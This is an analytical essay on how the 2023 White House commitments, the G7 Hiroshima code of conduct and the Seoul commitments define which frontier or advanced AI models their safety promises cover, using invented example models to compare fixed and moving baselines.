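# How voluntary AI commitments define the frontier and advanced AI models they cover

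## What a scope clause does and how one can be written

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise by an AI company to follow safety practices that no law requires, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. Companies release many models a year, which vary widely in size and ability, and the best-known promises cover only some of them. Anyone checking whether a company kept its promise therefore first needs to know which models it covered. The scope clause is the sentence or footnote that specifies them.

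Governments brokered three such sets of promises in 2023 and 2024. The Biden administration announced the first on 21 July 2023, with seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scope clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promises about particular models to generative ones "more powerful than the current industry frontier". On 30 October 2023 the G7 group of industrial democracies issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, guidance for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". According to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. The British and South Korean governments secured the third set at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024.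 The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed" the most advanced models. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, signed first, and more joined later.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, with its tools, filters and interface. One model can be used in many systems. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, describes a small number of well-resourced organisations that develop the best models and a larger number of smaller firms that build products on top of them. A scope clause that covers only models leaves out those smaller firms, while one that covers systems may include companies that have never trained a model.

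Most of the debate concerns foundation models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data and that a developer can adapt to a wide range of tasks. An example is the language model behind a chatbot, which has a much wider range of uses than a program that only composes music.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Policies often draw the line at 10^26 FLOP, which Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million or more. Lawmakers like this measure because models' abilities tend to rise with compute, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Institute for Law & AI) points out, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

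A scope clause most visibly affects which models get a system card (or model card), the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Under the White House text, companies commit to publishing these reports for significant new public releases "within scope", so they don't have to publish one for a model outside the clause.

### The choices a drafter faces

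A scope clause has to specify what kind of thing it covers. Models are the easiest to count, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that risk comes from software, hardware and a company's governance acting together, and that a model can do harm even if it is never released outside the company. They would have auditors examine the whole developer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead extends its definition to agents, groups of agents and robots built on frontier models. An older dispute concerns whether to regulate models at all. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), one camp would regulate uses, so that developers can experiment freely. The other would regulate models, so that the burden falls on developers and everyone else can use the technology as they choose. Carnegie thinks both camps face serious objections.

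A scope clause also needs a test for deciding what it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, sorts the possible tests by what they measure: the developer (such as its headcount or revenue), the resources used to make the model (compute or money), the model's results on evaluations, or its impact once people use it. A company can estimate its compute before training, but it learns the evaluation results only once the model exists and the number of users only after release. This timing limits what a clause can demand, since it is hard to hold a company to rules about training data if it discovers after release that the rules applied.

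Four invented models show how much the tests can differ in what they cover. In this example, the best model already on the market scores 80 on an agreed benchmark. The capability test covers any new model that scores above 80, the compute test any model above 10^26 FLOP, and the revenue test any model whose developer takes in more than $500 million a year.

| Invented model | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's yearly revenue | Capability test | Compute test | Revenue test |
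|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 84 | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | covered | covered | covered |
| Birch | 74 | 2 × 10^26 | $40 billion | not covered | covered | covered |
| Cedar | 85 | 4 × 10^25 | $60 million | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Dogwood | 60 | 5 × 10^24 | $40 billion | not covered | not covered | covered |

Only Alder falls under all three. Birch comes from a giant company and was expensive to train, but its performance is disappointing. Cedar is the most capable of the four, but it falls below both the compute line and the revenue line because a small firm trained it with relatively little compute. Lowering the compute line to 10^25 would bring Cedar in. Dogwood is weak and cheap, but if its developer builds it into every phone it sells, it may reach more people than the other three together. It would then be the first model covered by a test based on the number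 of users.

The Cedar example is plausible. Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic tests of company size because a small developer can have an influential model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are nearly as wary of compute and would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that developers can now derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado also notes that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

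A scope clause could also select models by how dangerous they are. In principle this is the best test, since danger is the reason for having the clause, but it is also the hardest to apply. Bommasani and colleagues call tests based on risk evaluations promising, though they also ask which evaluations anyone should trust.

Any comparison between models also needs a baseline, the model or models against which a company compares its new one. In the example, the baseline was the best score on the market, 80. If the drafter fixes it there permanently, almost every serious release will exceed it in two years, and the clause will cover more and more models. If the baseline rises with each better release, the covered group stays small, but a model as strong as today's best will by then fall outside it, even though it can do as much harm as before. Some drafters allow for a lag, as Brundage and colleagues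 do when they count as frontier any model no more than a year behind the best. Under that rule, if the best model of a year ago scored 70, Birch is covered again.

Compute thresholds have a similar problem, and two proposals differ on how they might change over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises, so that the rules reach only a few developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it might fall, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and models just under a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year. Raising the threshold keeps the number of covered models roughly steady, while lowering it keeps the level of ability steady, so a single threshold cannot do both.

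Who applies the test may matter as much as the test itself. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which they say led to widespread "null compliance." A legislature can reduce this problem by having an agency write the definition, and the agency can also update it faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. A purely voluntary commitment has no such agency, so each company applies the scope clause to its own product and interprets any vague wording itself.

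The last question is whether updating a model starts the obligations again. AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues think audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat a light risk assessment before "large updates", but acknowledge in a footnote that "large" still needs to be defined. They also describe a case in which one developer trains a model to just under a compute threshold and releases it openly, and another then trains it further, bringing the total above the threshold. Which of the two is the covered developer depends on how the clause is drafted.

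### Where "frontier" came from

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before policymakers adopted it. Brigitte Nerlich searched news and research databases for Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) and found uses of the phrase from about 2018, quite often in Chinese sources, where it meant leading-edge research and did not suggest danger.

"Frontier" became a policy term within a few months of 2023. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues used it in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) for models that come close to or exceed the average abilities of the most capable existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper on 6 July. The White House commitments followed on 21 July, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted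 frontier models. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, two Washington think tanks held workshops that summer on how a regulation might define frontier AI, with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. By September, the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

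Nerlich quotes Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, who complained that OpenAI had coined the term and that the British government had let the industry set its agenda. The first claim seems too strong, since most of the people who wrote the July paper came from universities, think tanks and elsewhere. But some came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so companies that would be subject to the definition did help write it.

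### Two definitions from July 2023

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or by evading human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founding announcement that all four companies published, defines the term without mentioning danger, as a large model that is useful for many different tasks and has abilities beyond those of "the most advanced existing models".

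A new model that beats every rival at translation and essay writing is a frontier model under the Forum's definition, even if thorough tests show that it would be useless to a weapon-maker. Under the danger-based definition, it stops being one once the tests show this. If a new model only equals last year's best, and last year's best has turned out to help novices make weapons, the danger-based definition covers the new model. The Forum's definition does not, because the new model doesn't exceed the old one.

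The problem with the danger-based definition is that a developer must know something about a model's dangers before it can tell whether it has to test for them. Anderljung and colleagues address this partly with the word "could". Their definition includes models that might be dangerous, since many of the precautions have to come before anyone knows. They also thought it prudent for regulators to assume that any next-generation, state-of-the-art model could qualify. On that assumption, the two definitions of July 2023 covered nearly the same models and would diverge only later, once dangerous abilities had spread to models well behind the leaders. Some of the paper's authors still preferred a capability-based definition, perhaps one that covered any model trained with more compute than those already deployed.

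An appendix to the paper describes a hybrid that deserves more attention than it got. A regulator would take as the baseline the most capable model that tests have shown to lack dangerous abilities, and cover only models that exceed it. This baseline rises when there is evidence that a more capable model is safe, whereas in the Forum's version a competitor's release is enough to raise it. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say in advance which models exceed the baseline, because a newer model trained with less compute may still be more capable if its algorithm or data are better.

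The Frontier Model Forum's wording also has a flaw. Read literally, it stops covering a record-breaking model soon after release, because that model is now one of the "existing models", and it never covers a rival that only matches the leader. This makes it an odd basis for membership in a group whose members must "develop and deploy frontier models". For membership purposes, the Forum has since changed the definition to a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", and says it intentionally made the definition broader to include more organisations. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) still finds no single agreed definition of frontier AI.

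### Narrow or broad

One argument for a narrow scope is that careful testing takes experts and time, which are scarce and should go to models whose abilities nobody yet knows. A new frontier model may have abilities that its developer did not foresee, whereas the public has had months to find out what an older, weaker one can do. Narrow rules also burden fewer developers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and each does so once or twice a year. Anderljung and colleagues want clear exemptions so that small firms and academic groups, whose models add little to the overall risk, need not worry about whether they are covered. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and adds that it blurs the line between exceptional models and ordinary ones.

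But weaker models do harm too, and far more people may use them. Nerlich quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who says that searching for risks that may never exist distracts from the inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote that the risks of current systems need urgent attention. A model can also become more dangerous after release, as users find new ways to prompt it, developers give it new tools, and abilities that no one noticed in testing turn up months later.

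Maldonado replies that other laws should deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, since those harms depend on how people use a system. This seems right for legislation, provided those other laws exist. It works less well for a voluntary promise to publish, because a hospital or school that buys last year's second-best model would also want to read its system card, and writing one costs much less than months of testing for weapons knowledge. A drafter need not choose one scope for every duty. Bommasani and colleagues frame the design question as which companies must comply with which obligations. On that view, a text could require the expensive tests only for the few most advanced models and still require a basic report on every major release.

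## The White House commitments of July and September 2023

The White House text of July 2023 has one scope clause near the top, which governs both the costly tests for weapons knowledge and the basic public report. "Where commitments mention particular models", the clause limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives the example of models more powerful than any "currently released" ones, which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

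### The July clause, phrase by phrase

The opening condition is odd if read literally, because none of the eight commitments mentions a particular model. GPT-4 and the other named models appear only in the scope clause. The drafters presumably meant commitments about how a company handles individual models, rather than general promises such as supporting research. They probably had in mind the five commitments that contain the words "in scope" or "within scope".

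"Generative models" produce text, images, sound or other content. The term excludes software that scores job applicants or flags suspicious payments, however powerful it is. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) and their colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the announcement in *Noteworthy*. Fist observed in one note that narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth also seem to be excluded. Image generators are an exception because they have their own baseline, DALL-E 2.

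"Overall more powerful" requires comparing whole models, but the text contains no method for doing so. A company could use benchmark scores, training compute or its users' preferences, and these can rank models differently. Similarly, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House's 2026 framework lacks a clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The word "overall" also leaves out some worrying models. A model that is far better than GPT-4 at chemistry but worse at everything else is probably not more powerful overall, so a company could release it without the promised tests, even though chemical weapons are among the first risks the White House lists for testing.

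The word "more" excludes the most models. A new model that only equals GPT-4 is not more powerful than the frontier, so the commitments do not cover it. Fist pointed this out three days after the announcement and called GPT-4 the best general-purpose system of the day. Any of the other six companies could therefore have released a model equal to GPT-4 that summer, with no red-teaming and no report, without breaking its commitments.

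EDRM's legal commentary *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023) mistakenly took the clause to include GPT-4 and its equivalents. Davis Wright Tremaine's law-firm summary *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) correctly treated the commitments as limited to the next generation of models. The Associated Press (2023) also wrote of "the next generation of AI systems". EDRM's mistake is understandable, because alongside the full text the White House published a fact sheet in which the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", without limiting which systems this covers.

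The list of named models has little effect on which models are covered. The parenthesis begins with "e.g.", so the named models are only examples, and a new model has to beat every released model, listed or not. Leaving out Meta's Llama 2, which had come out days before the announcement, therefore makes no difference. If GPT-4 was the best of the listed models, naming Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan also added nothing to the test.

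Of the models listed in the clause, only DALL-E 2 affects its scope, because it implies that companies should compare image generators with other image generators. The clause lists no equivalent for sound or video, so a company about to launch a voice generator can't tell which model to compare it with. If the comparison is with GPT-4, probably no voice generator would ever be in scope.

Because the example refers to "released" models, a company can't exempt a model more powerful than any released before it from the commitments by arguing that it or a rival has a stronger unreleased model.

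### Which commitments the clause limits

The commitments repeatedly mention red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws, and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Commitment | Scope clause applies | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts | yes | "major public releases" of new models |
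| 2. Share information about risks | no | none |
| 3. Protect model weights | yes | unreleased weights only |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | yes | none |
| 5. Mark AI-generated content | yes | sound and images only; public systems launched after the company has a marking method |
| 6. Publish reports on abilities, limits and tests | yes | "new significant model public releases" |
| 7. Research societal risks | no | none |
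| 8. Build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | no | none |

The three commitments without a scope limit are also very hard to break. A company can largely meet the information-sharing commitment by joining a forum, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that all sixteen eventual signatories had joined one. On societal risks, companies commit only "generally" to measures such as advancing privacy and protecting children. The promises an outsider could check most easily, such as publishing a report on a given model, all depend on the scope clause.

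The red-teaming and reporting commitments cover only new models that are released publicly. Even a model that outperforms everything on the market is exempt from red-teaming if its release isn't "major", and from reporting if its release isn't "significant". The White House defined neither word, and it is unclear whether the two are supposed to differ. It is also unclear whether a large update to an old model counts as new. A model that a company uses only internally needs no red-teaming or report under these commitments, though the company still has to protect its weights.

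The commitment to protect model weights stops applying when a company decides to publish them. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", because other people can then strip out the safeguards. An uncensored version of Llama 2 appeared online one day after Meta released the model. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the commitments also contain no rule for how bad test results should affect a decision to release. They add that the companies differed widely on open release and had evidently not reached agreement.

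The commitments on rewards and on marking content apply to "systems within scope", but the scope clause defines only models. Presumably a system is in scope if it runs on a model that is. But many products use several models, and it is unclear from the text whether a product is covered if only one of its models qualifies. A company can meet the commitment on rewards by adding its AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws.

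The commitment on marking content fits poorly with the scope clause. Four of the five named models mainly produce text, but companies promised to mark only sound and images. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought this was a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems at the time generally worked with text. If a company had built a text-only successor to GPT-4, the clause would have covered the model, but the company would have had no content to mark. The promise also takes effect only once a company has developed a marking method, so a company that is slow to develop one stays exempt for longer.

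The July text allowed companies to make additional commitments, and Microsoft (2023) published its own list, dated 19 July. Instead of using a frontier baseline, Microsoft committed to keep testing "its AI systems" before release, regardless of how they compared with other models, and to have experts from outside the product team red-team its "high-risk systems". Microsoft had to decide which systems were high-risk, but one of its weaker models could qualify if people used it for something dangerous.

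### What "current" means

The "current industry frontier" could mean the frontier when the companies signed or the frontier when a company releases a new model. On the first reading, the baseline stays at GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and almost every later flagship model exceeds it. On the second, the baseline rises with each better model, so a new model exceeds it only by being more powerful than every model already released.

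An invented series of releases shows how far apart the two readings are. Suppose that three companies, Heron, Kestrel and Wren, sign the July text and that everyone accepts one benchmark as the measure of overall power. On signing day, Heron has the best model on the market, with a score of 60. Kestrel's best model scores 50 and Wren's scores 40. Seven releases follow, in this order:

| Release | Score | Best score already on the market | Fixed baseline (60) | Moving baseline |
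|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Lite | 58 | 60 | out | out |
| Kestrel 2 | 60 | 60 | out | out |
| Heron 2 | 68 | 60 | in | in |
| Kestrel 3 | 66 | 68 | in | out |
| Heron 2 Mini | 62 | 68 | in | out |
| Wren 2 | 75 | 68 | in | in |
| Heron 3 | 74 | 75 | in | out |

Five of the seven models are in scope under the fixed baseline, and two are in scope under the moving baseline. Kestrel 2 is out of scope under both because it only ties with the old leader.

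Heron 3 shows the problem with the moving baseline. It is the best model Heron has made, and it scores 14 points more than any model that existed when the companies signed. But Heron doesn't have to test it or report on it, because Wren released a slightly better model first. If Heron had released first, the commitments would have covered both models. A company's obligations therefore depend partly on a rival's launch date, which it usually doesn't know in advance. A careful company would have to test anyway in case its model turned out to be the leader, but a careless one could skip the tests and hope that a rival releases a better model first.

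The fixed baseline, by contrast, covers even Heron 2 Mini, a cheap, small model well behind the leader at its release.

The text contains some evidence for each reading. The named list supports a fixed baseline, because those models were the best available in July 2023 and would soon be out of date. The words "major" and "significant" also support it. They help narrow the scope if the baseline is fixed and more models pass it over time, but they add little if the baseline moves, because a model that surpasses every rival is nearly always a major release. But "frontier" normally means something that moves. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, which could take years, and it would be strange for a promise about the frontier to stay at GPT-4 for that long. OpenAI seems to have favoured the moving baseline, since in 2025 it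 pointed CyberScoop to the clause when the outlet asked about GPT-4.1.

Both readings are defensible. The wording supports the fixed one slightly more, but the drafters didn't include a date, which would have settled the matter.

The choice also affects duties that continue over time. A company that trains a model more capable than any on the market and keeps it unreleased has to guard the weights closely. If a rival then releases a better model, a moving baseline takes the first company's model out of scope, and the duty to guard it lapses even though the model is just as dangerous. This probably matters little in practice. As Fist noted, training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies had a financial reason to protect the weights anyway.

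The commitments have no enforcement mechanism, but Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A company facing such a case over an untested model could reasonably argue from the word "current" that the commitments never covered that model.

### Criticism and defence in 2023

Fist gave both the clearest criticism of the clause and the best defence of it. Fist pointed out how much it excludes, but also called frontier models an important category to regulate and cited the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had two CNAS authors. The seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computers to build such models. Far more companies can build narrow systems, and Fist thought it would be "near impossible" to get voluntary promises from all of them.

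This is a good reason for the White House to have approached these seven companies and left narrow systems for later. It doesn't explain why the companies could exclude their own general-purpose models whenever those were no better than GPT-4. The companies were already taking part, so covering their other major releases would have required no new signatures.

The companies said little about the clause. When OpenAI republished the July text on its website, it described its aim as refining practices for "highly capable foundation models like the ones that we produce". GPT-4 was one of those models, so this aim supports a broader clause than the one OpenAI signed. The Frontier Model Forum's founding definition, published five days later, uses the same strict comparison. This suggests that the four founding companies were comfortable with the wording, but the Forum's announcement contains no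 argument for it.

A promise to test before release can't apply to models that are already out. This justifies the clause in limiting the commitments to new models, but not in limiting them to better ones.

### The September clause

A second group of companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Under the July clause, most of them would have committed to very little, since a company well behind the frontier may never release a model that surpasses it.

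The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for this group, therefore uses a different baseline. A generative model is in scope only if it is more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". The list of named models is gone, but the eight commitments are otherwise nearly the same, with a few softer phrases. The introduction adds an acknowledgement that companies' responsibilities depend on their roles, and signatories need to give attention to the listed dangers in red-teaming only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

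If Heron, Kestrel and Wren had signed this text instead, each would compare its new models only with its own earlier ones. Kestrel 2 would now be in scope because it scores 60 against Kestrel's previous best of 50, although it only ties with the market leader. Kestrel 3, Wren 2, Heron 2 and Heron 3 also beat their predecessors. Only Heron Lite and Heron 2 Mini would still be out of scope, so five of the seven releases would be in scope even if the baseline moves.

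"Current" is as ambiguous here as it was in July, but less depends on it. If the baseline stays at each company's best model on signing day, Heron 2 Mini is also covered, because it beats Heron's old score of 60, and nothing else changes. Each new flagship usually improves on the company's last one, so it is covered on either reading, and the readings differ only on the cheaper versions.

The main weakness of the September clause is that it can leave out the smaller, faster versions that companies often release with a large model. These may reach far more people because they cost less to run. Since the baseline moves, a company has to test and report on only the large model. A small version that beats last year's flagship is in scope if the company launches it before the large one, but not if it launches it a week after.

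The word "produced" creates another gap. The July example referred to released models, but the September comparison is with the best model the company has produced, released or not. A signatory could train a very strong model, keep it for internal use, and sell a weaker version derived from it. The weaker version would fall outside the clause even if it was the best model the company had ever released.

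The September text also has no separate baseline for images. Adobe and Stability AI are best known for image generators, so each could compare a new generator with its previous one. But a company that makes both image and language models would have to decide which is its most advanced, and it isn't obvious what "most advanced" would mean across the two types.

The clause may not apply to anything at signatories that build few models. Palantir sells data platforms, and Scale AI tests other developers' models and sells software to the military. If such a company builds its product on someone else's model, it has arguably not "produced" a model, so it has neither a baseline nor a release to compare with it. Only the three commitments without scope wording would then apply. If the company later trains its first model, one could argue that the model is in scope because it exceeds a baseline of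 nothing, or that the comparison has no meaning without an earlier model. The text doesn't specify whether adapting another company's model counts as producing one.

If the baseline moves, a July signatory that releases a model just behind the world's best has no duty to test or report on it, but a September signatory that releases a far weaker model does if it is the best the company has made. The companies most able to build dangerous models could therefore have the lighter obligations.

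### Which text Apple signed

Apple joined on 26 July 2024, but the public record does not show which of the two texts it signed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states only that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments" and that fifteen companies had already made them, although those fifteen had signed two different texts. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI* (2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, who called the decision "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products Apple had presented in June but did not specify a version. Wang and colleagues list Apple as a third phase of signing, also without specifying a version.

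The September text is the better guess for what Apple signed, since it was newer and officials had written it for companies that joined late. Under that text, each new model that beats Apple's previous best would be covered. Under the July text, Apple would owe a test or a report only for a model better than the whole industry's frontier, and some of its models are small enough to run on a phone. The July text would also raise the problem of what "current" means again, because the frontier when Apple signed was a year ahead of the frontier when the other companies signed.

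### How researchers scored the companies

Checking whether the companies kept their promises requires first deciding which models to examine. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scoring all sixteen signatories on what each had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgements and agreed on about 76% of them. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording and uncertainty about how the commitments applied to each company. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%.

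For any indicator that concerns a specific model, Wang and colleagues looked only at the company's flagship, which they define as the model they judge most prominent or most capable. They used o1 for OpenAI, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, and Phi-4 for Microsoft. They defend this rule on the grounds that the September clause refers to each company's "most advanced model", that the July clause names several flagships, and that companies tend to build most of their products on the flagship. They acknowledge that other models may also be in scope.

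The rule is practical, but the texts support it less than they appear to. Both clauses mention flagships as the models that a covered model must surpass. The July list includes GPT-4 and Claude 2 because the commitments do not apply to them. For the September signatories, the rule works well if the flagship is newer than the signature, because the clause then covers the company's latest and best model. For the July signatories, it works with a fixed baseline if the flagship surpasses GPT-4. With a moving baseline, only a flagship that led the entire industry at its release would count, and at most a few of the seven companies could have released one. A low score therefore shows that a company published little evidence of the promised practices, but doesn't prove that it broke a promise.

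Some companies described their duties much as Wang and colleagues did. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for progress statements and published their replies. Amazon wrote that it red-teams its "most advanced foundation models", which is closer to the September clause than to the July clause it had signed. Google referred to red-teaming "our frontier models" but did not define the term. Neither reply limits the testing to models that outperform all others in the industry.

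When a commitment didn't apply to a company at all, Wang and colleagues usually gave the company full marks. Fourteen of the sixteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no sound or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

One decision of this kind noticeably changed the results on weight security. The paper contains two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, which differ because of one company, Palantir. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier developer. Counting those points raises the average for all sixteen companies to 22.9% and Palantir's own total from 37% to 47%. Scale AI's flagship in the study is also a product and not a model, but the company got no default points and scored zero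 on the same three indicators.

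## The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came three months after the first White House commitments and describes its scope much more loosely. It offers voluntary guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models", and also names generative systems. Its 11 actions, which cover areas including testing, public reporting, security and the marking of AI-generated content, use the shorter term "advanced AI systems".

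### What the definition leaves open

"Most advanced" implies a ranking, but the code doesn't specify how to rank systems or where the cutoff falls. The term could cover the top three systems in the world or the top fifty. The code lacks the baseline and list of examples in the July White House clause, and it has no compute threshold. It also doesn't assign an agency or panel to settle doubtful cases, so each organisation decides for itself.

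The definition has no cut-off date either, but the covered group presumably changes as better systems appear, because a system is among the most advanced only in comparison with others of its time. The G7 also called the code a "living document" and promised to review it as the technology developed.

The short form "advanced AI systems" can mislead readers who know only the code's title or who turn straight to one of its actions. Strictly, it stands for the whole definition, including the word "most", but these readers see only "advanced", which describes many more systems than "most advanced" does.

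The word "including" introduces foundation models and generative systems as examples, so the code can cover other kinds of system too. Software that balances a power grid or reads medical scans may not generate text, images or sound. If it doesn't, the White House clause excludes it however capable it is, but the code covers it if it is among the most advanced AI systems. The code's list of risks for developers to consider fits this wider reading because it includes the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure.

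The code also covers systems, whereas the White House clause defined only models. The code could therefore cover a company that builds an advanced product on someone else's model.

### Limits on the duties

Most of the qualifiers in the G7's code apply to the actions it recommends rather than to its definition of the AI systems it covers. Organisations should follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and the eight-page code uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" more than a dozen times. Developers should look for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber abilities, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias, but only "as appropriate".

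The code uses a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no test. If one company released a leading system for summarising medical records and another released a leading general-purpose model, the code could cover both. The first company could reasonably concentrate on privacy and on errors that harm patients, and skip the tests for weapons knowledge, but the second could not reasonably skip those tests.

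Scaling the commitments to the risks makes a broad definition easier to accept, because developers have little to do when the risks are low. But developers have to judge the risks before they have run the tests, a drawback shared by the danger-based definition of Anderljung and colleagues.

### "Significant" releases

The code is more specific about which systems should have public reports. Developers should publish transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", with details of the safety evaluations, important limitations, effects such as discrimination, and red-teaming results. They should also keep these reports up to date. This partly covers updates to older systems, since a report needs revising when an update changes what the system can do, even if the update wouldn't be considered a new release.

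The White House text also limited reports to "significant" releases, so the main difference is the standard a model must meet to be covered. Of the invented releases used above, Heron 3 and Kestrel 2 are plainly among the most advanced systems, although the moving White House baseline left out Heron 3 for being one point behind the leader, and both baselines left out Kestrel 2, which tied with the leader. Heron 2 Mini, the cheap model, is a harder case. It scored 62 against the leader's 68, but only two models on the market were better, and a critic could fairly argue that third place is enough to count as one of the most advanced systems.

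The code also covers narrower models more easily than the July clause does. The July clause probably left out voice generators, but the best one on the market could reasonably count as one of the most advanced generative systems under the code.

None of this is certain, since a company could insist that "most advanced" means only its flagships. It could more easily accept that a system is advanced but deny that the release is significant. The code doesn't define "significant", which could refer to a jump in ability, the number of users or a new kind of risk. Cheap models often meet one of these criteria but not the others. Heron 2 Mini does nothing that Heron 2 couldn't do, but it may reach ten times as many people. Heron can call it a smaller edition of a model it has already reported on, a critic can point to the number of users, and both readings fit the text equally well.

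The code doesn't specify when a report is due, either. A company that has published no report by launch day can therefore accept that the release is significant and say the report will follow.

### Which systems organisations reported on

The code names no signatories. The best evidence of who follows it, and for which systems, comes from a questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built at the G7's request. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group CAIDP, twenty organisations piloted the questionnaire in 2024, the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, and the first reports appeared on 22 April. CAIDP counts 17 organisations in that first wave, while the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* counts 19.

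By then the scope had already grown. In December 2023, G7 ministers agreed that the Hiroshima guiding principles, on which the code builds, should also apply to "all AI actors" (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The OECD then opened its framework to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems. According to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This is close to the OECD's general definition of AI and would include a spam filter. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), the business lobby Business at OECD still described the framework as one for developers of "the most advanced AI systems".

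The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, has 39 questions, but none asks which systems an organisation counts as advanced. The closest asks how the organisation's public documentation reflects "new significant releases". The answers differ widely across five reports: Google's entry in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and four reports titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), by OpenAI, KDDI, TELUS Digital and Fayston Preparatory School.

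OpenAI wrote that it typically publishes system cards for significant releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities" or bring "novel net-new risks". This is narrower than the code, which doesn't require significant releases to meet either condition. OpenAI's list of system cards goes well beyond its best general-purpose models and includes the video generator Sora, the small reasoning model o3-mini and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The list doesn't include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the day before the date on its report.

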